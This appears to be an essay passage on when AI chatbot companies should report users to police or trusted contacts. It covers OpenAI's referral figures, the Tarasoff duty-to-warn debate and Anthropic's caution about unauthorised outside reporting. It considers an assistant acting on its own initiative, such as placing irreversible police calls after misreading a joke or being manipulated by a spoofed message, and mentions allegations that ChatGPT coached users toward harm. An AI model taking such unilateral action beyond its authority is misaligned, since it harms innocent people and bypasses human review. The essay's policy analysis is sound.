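OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for judging that number. We would need to know how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many referrals concerned a real threat, and what the police did. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* (2026) reports that OpenAI will publish its first safety report on this work in early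 2027 and then one every six months. The most useful figure in these reports would be a count of mistaken referrals, because without it nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI is overcautious or still misses most threats.

On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause the accounts of users who have several such conversations. This can prevent the assistant from feeding an obsession, but it raises the same problem as a ban. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* also reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media found ChatGPT's alerts to parents often came late or not at all when teenagers' accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Unreliable alerts can be worse than none, because a parent who has switched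 them on may assume all is well when none arrive.

AI companies follow different policies on suspicious conversations, according to Matthew Trail, a legal researcher at Goethe University quoted in the AZB. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Suits like this will push companies towards reporting more.

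### Does fear of a report keep people silent?

Miers and Yeh think this pressure will do harm. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, and they believe one reason is fear of intervention without consent. Some people won't call the 988 crisis line because they fear it will send the police, even though 988 treats that as a last resort. Chatbots can reach some of these people. Miers and Yeh argue that users speak openly partly because chatbot companies have generally not contacted the police. If companies had to report them, users might say nothing or turn to places with less support.

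Justice Clark made the same argument in 1976 about psychotherapy. He thought a duty to warn would keep some potentially violent people from seeking treatment, stop others from speaking frankly, and destroy the trust on which treatment depends. He predicted "a net increase in violence". The majority called the harm that a warning would do to the patient "uncertain and conjectural". Neither side had figures that could settle the matter. Psychotherapy has survived in the many states that adopted some version of *Tarasoff*, but its survival doesn't show how many people avoided treatment because of the duty.

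The evidence about chatbots is also indirect. Miers and Yeh cite findings that people are often more candid with computers, and The AZB mentions an Australian study in which children seemed more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. Fear of being reported could explain both findings, but so could shame or the wish not to burden anyone, just as well, and those feelings would remain whatever a company's rules about the police. The 988 example is more informative because it shows that people act on what they *believe* will happen. A company that never calls the police about suicidal users therefore gains nothing from that policy if users assume that it does call.

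OpenAI could test the claim, since it has already estimated what share of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A sharp fall in that share after it publicised its rules might mean that some people had stopped confiding, but it might also mean that fewer were in danger or that the detector had changed. A better test would be to show a random group of users a short, clear notice of the rules and compare them with everyone else. This would also show whether telling people that nobody will call the police about their suicidal thoughts makes them *more* willing to talk.

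Until someone runs such a test, the argument deserves more weight in some cases than in others. It is strong against compulsory police reports about suicidal adults, who are the people most likely to be frightened into silence and may lose the only conversation they were having. It is weak against Trusted Contact, because nobody has to use it, and weaker still against reporting someone who is planning an attack. If fear keeps him from confiding in an assistant, the company loses a warning, but he also loses any help the assistant might have given him. The hardest case is someone who has violent thoughts, hates them and wants to talk. Clark was thinking of such patients, and a rule that reports only credible threats protects them best.

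Assistants don't offer full confidentiality. OpenAI recorded 146 government requests for users' content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In Missouri, a student let police search his phone, where they found a ChatGPT conversation about damaging parked cars that prosecutors used as evidence. Altman said in 2025 that conversations with chatbots ought to be confidential, but users would be unwise to assume they are.

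### Should an assistant make the call itself?

Under OpenAI's published procedures, software flags a conversation, but people decide whether to tell anyone. Even the short notice to a trusted contact goes out only after trained staff review the case. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic addresses the related question of reporting serious human wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. It asks Claude to rule this out in practice for now, because it does not yet trust Claude's judgement about when such reporting would be justified.

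That caution makes sense for emergencies too. An assistant that can send messages or place calls may misread a joke, a novel in progress or a training exercise, and it can't take back a call to the police. If the billing assistant could call emergency services but had only the customer's old address, it might send officers to strangers while she needed help somewhere else. Someone who wanted to frighten a former partner could write to the service in her name, claim to have a gun, and get the assistant to send armed police to her house. A human reviewer could make these mistakes too, but could also check other records, ask a colleague, and notice that the same story had arrived twice that week.

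Human review takes time, however. OpenAI aims to review Trusted Contact cases in under an hour, which is quick for alerting a friend but may be far too slow after an overdose. An assistant can avoid this delay by getting the user's agreement before or during the emergency. If a customer writes that she can't reach the phone and asks for an ambulance, an assistant that can call one should do so and pass on what she has said about her location. Because she asked for the call, the objection to an assistant acting on its own initiative doesn't apply. A user could also agree in advance. Some smartwatches already detect a hard fall, ask the wearer whether she is all right, and call the emergency services if she doesn't respond.

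Herman's demand to talk first with the person helped would roughly require the assistant to tell a user what it has in mind before alerting anyone about her danger to herself. It should also ask whom she would like to know, and listen if she explains why calling her family would make things worse. Trusted Contact partly meets this demand, since ChatGPT tells the user that her contact may hear from it and suggests ways for her to start the conversation herself. Like the medical bracelets and donor cards that Herman mentions, the choice of contact records what the user wanted while she was able to say so. Herman's exception for emergencies applies when talking is no longer possible, as when a customer who has reported an overdose stops answering. A person at the company, if one is available, may then call for help without her agreement.

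When the danger is to somebody else, Herman's view gives a reason to do more than call the police, because the potential victim is the person being helped and should have a say in how to protect herself. If Tatiana Tarasoff had been warned, she could have stayed in Brazil, moved house, or told her brother, who shared a flat with Poddar that autumn, not to live with him. Police officers who had met Poddar once couldn't make those choices for her. OpenAI's published rules provide for telling the police but don't mention warning the person under threat. A company that knows who that person is should normally warn them too, unless the police have good reason to think a warning would put them in more danger.

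During working hours, the billing assistant can also pass the conversation to the operator's staff without contacting any outsider. The customer wrote to the business, so its employees learn nothing that she didn't choose to tell the company, and she loses little privacy. An employee can phone her, ask where she is and, if she has stopped responding, decide whether to call an ambulance. At night the assistant can't reach anyone, so the customer has only its advice and whatever help she can get herself.
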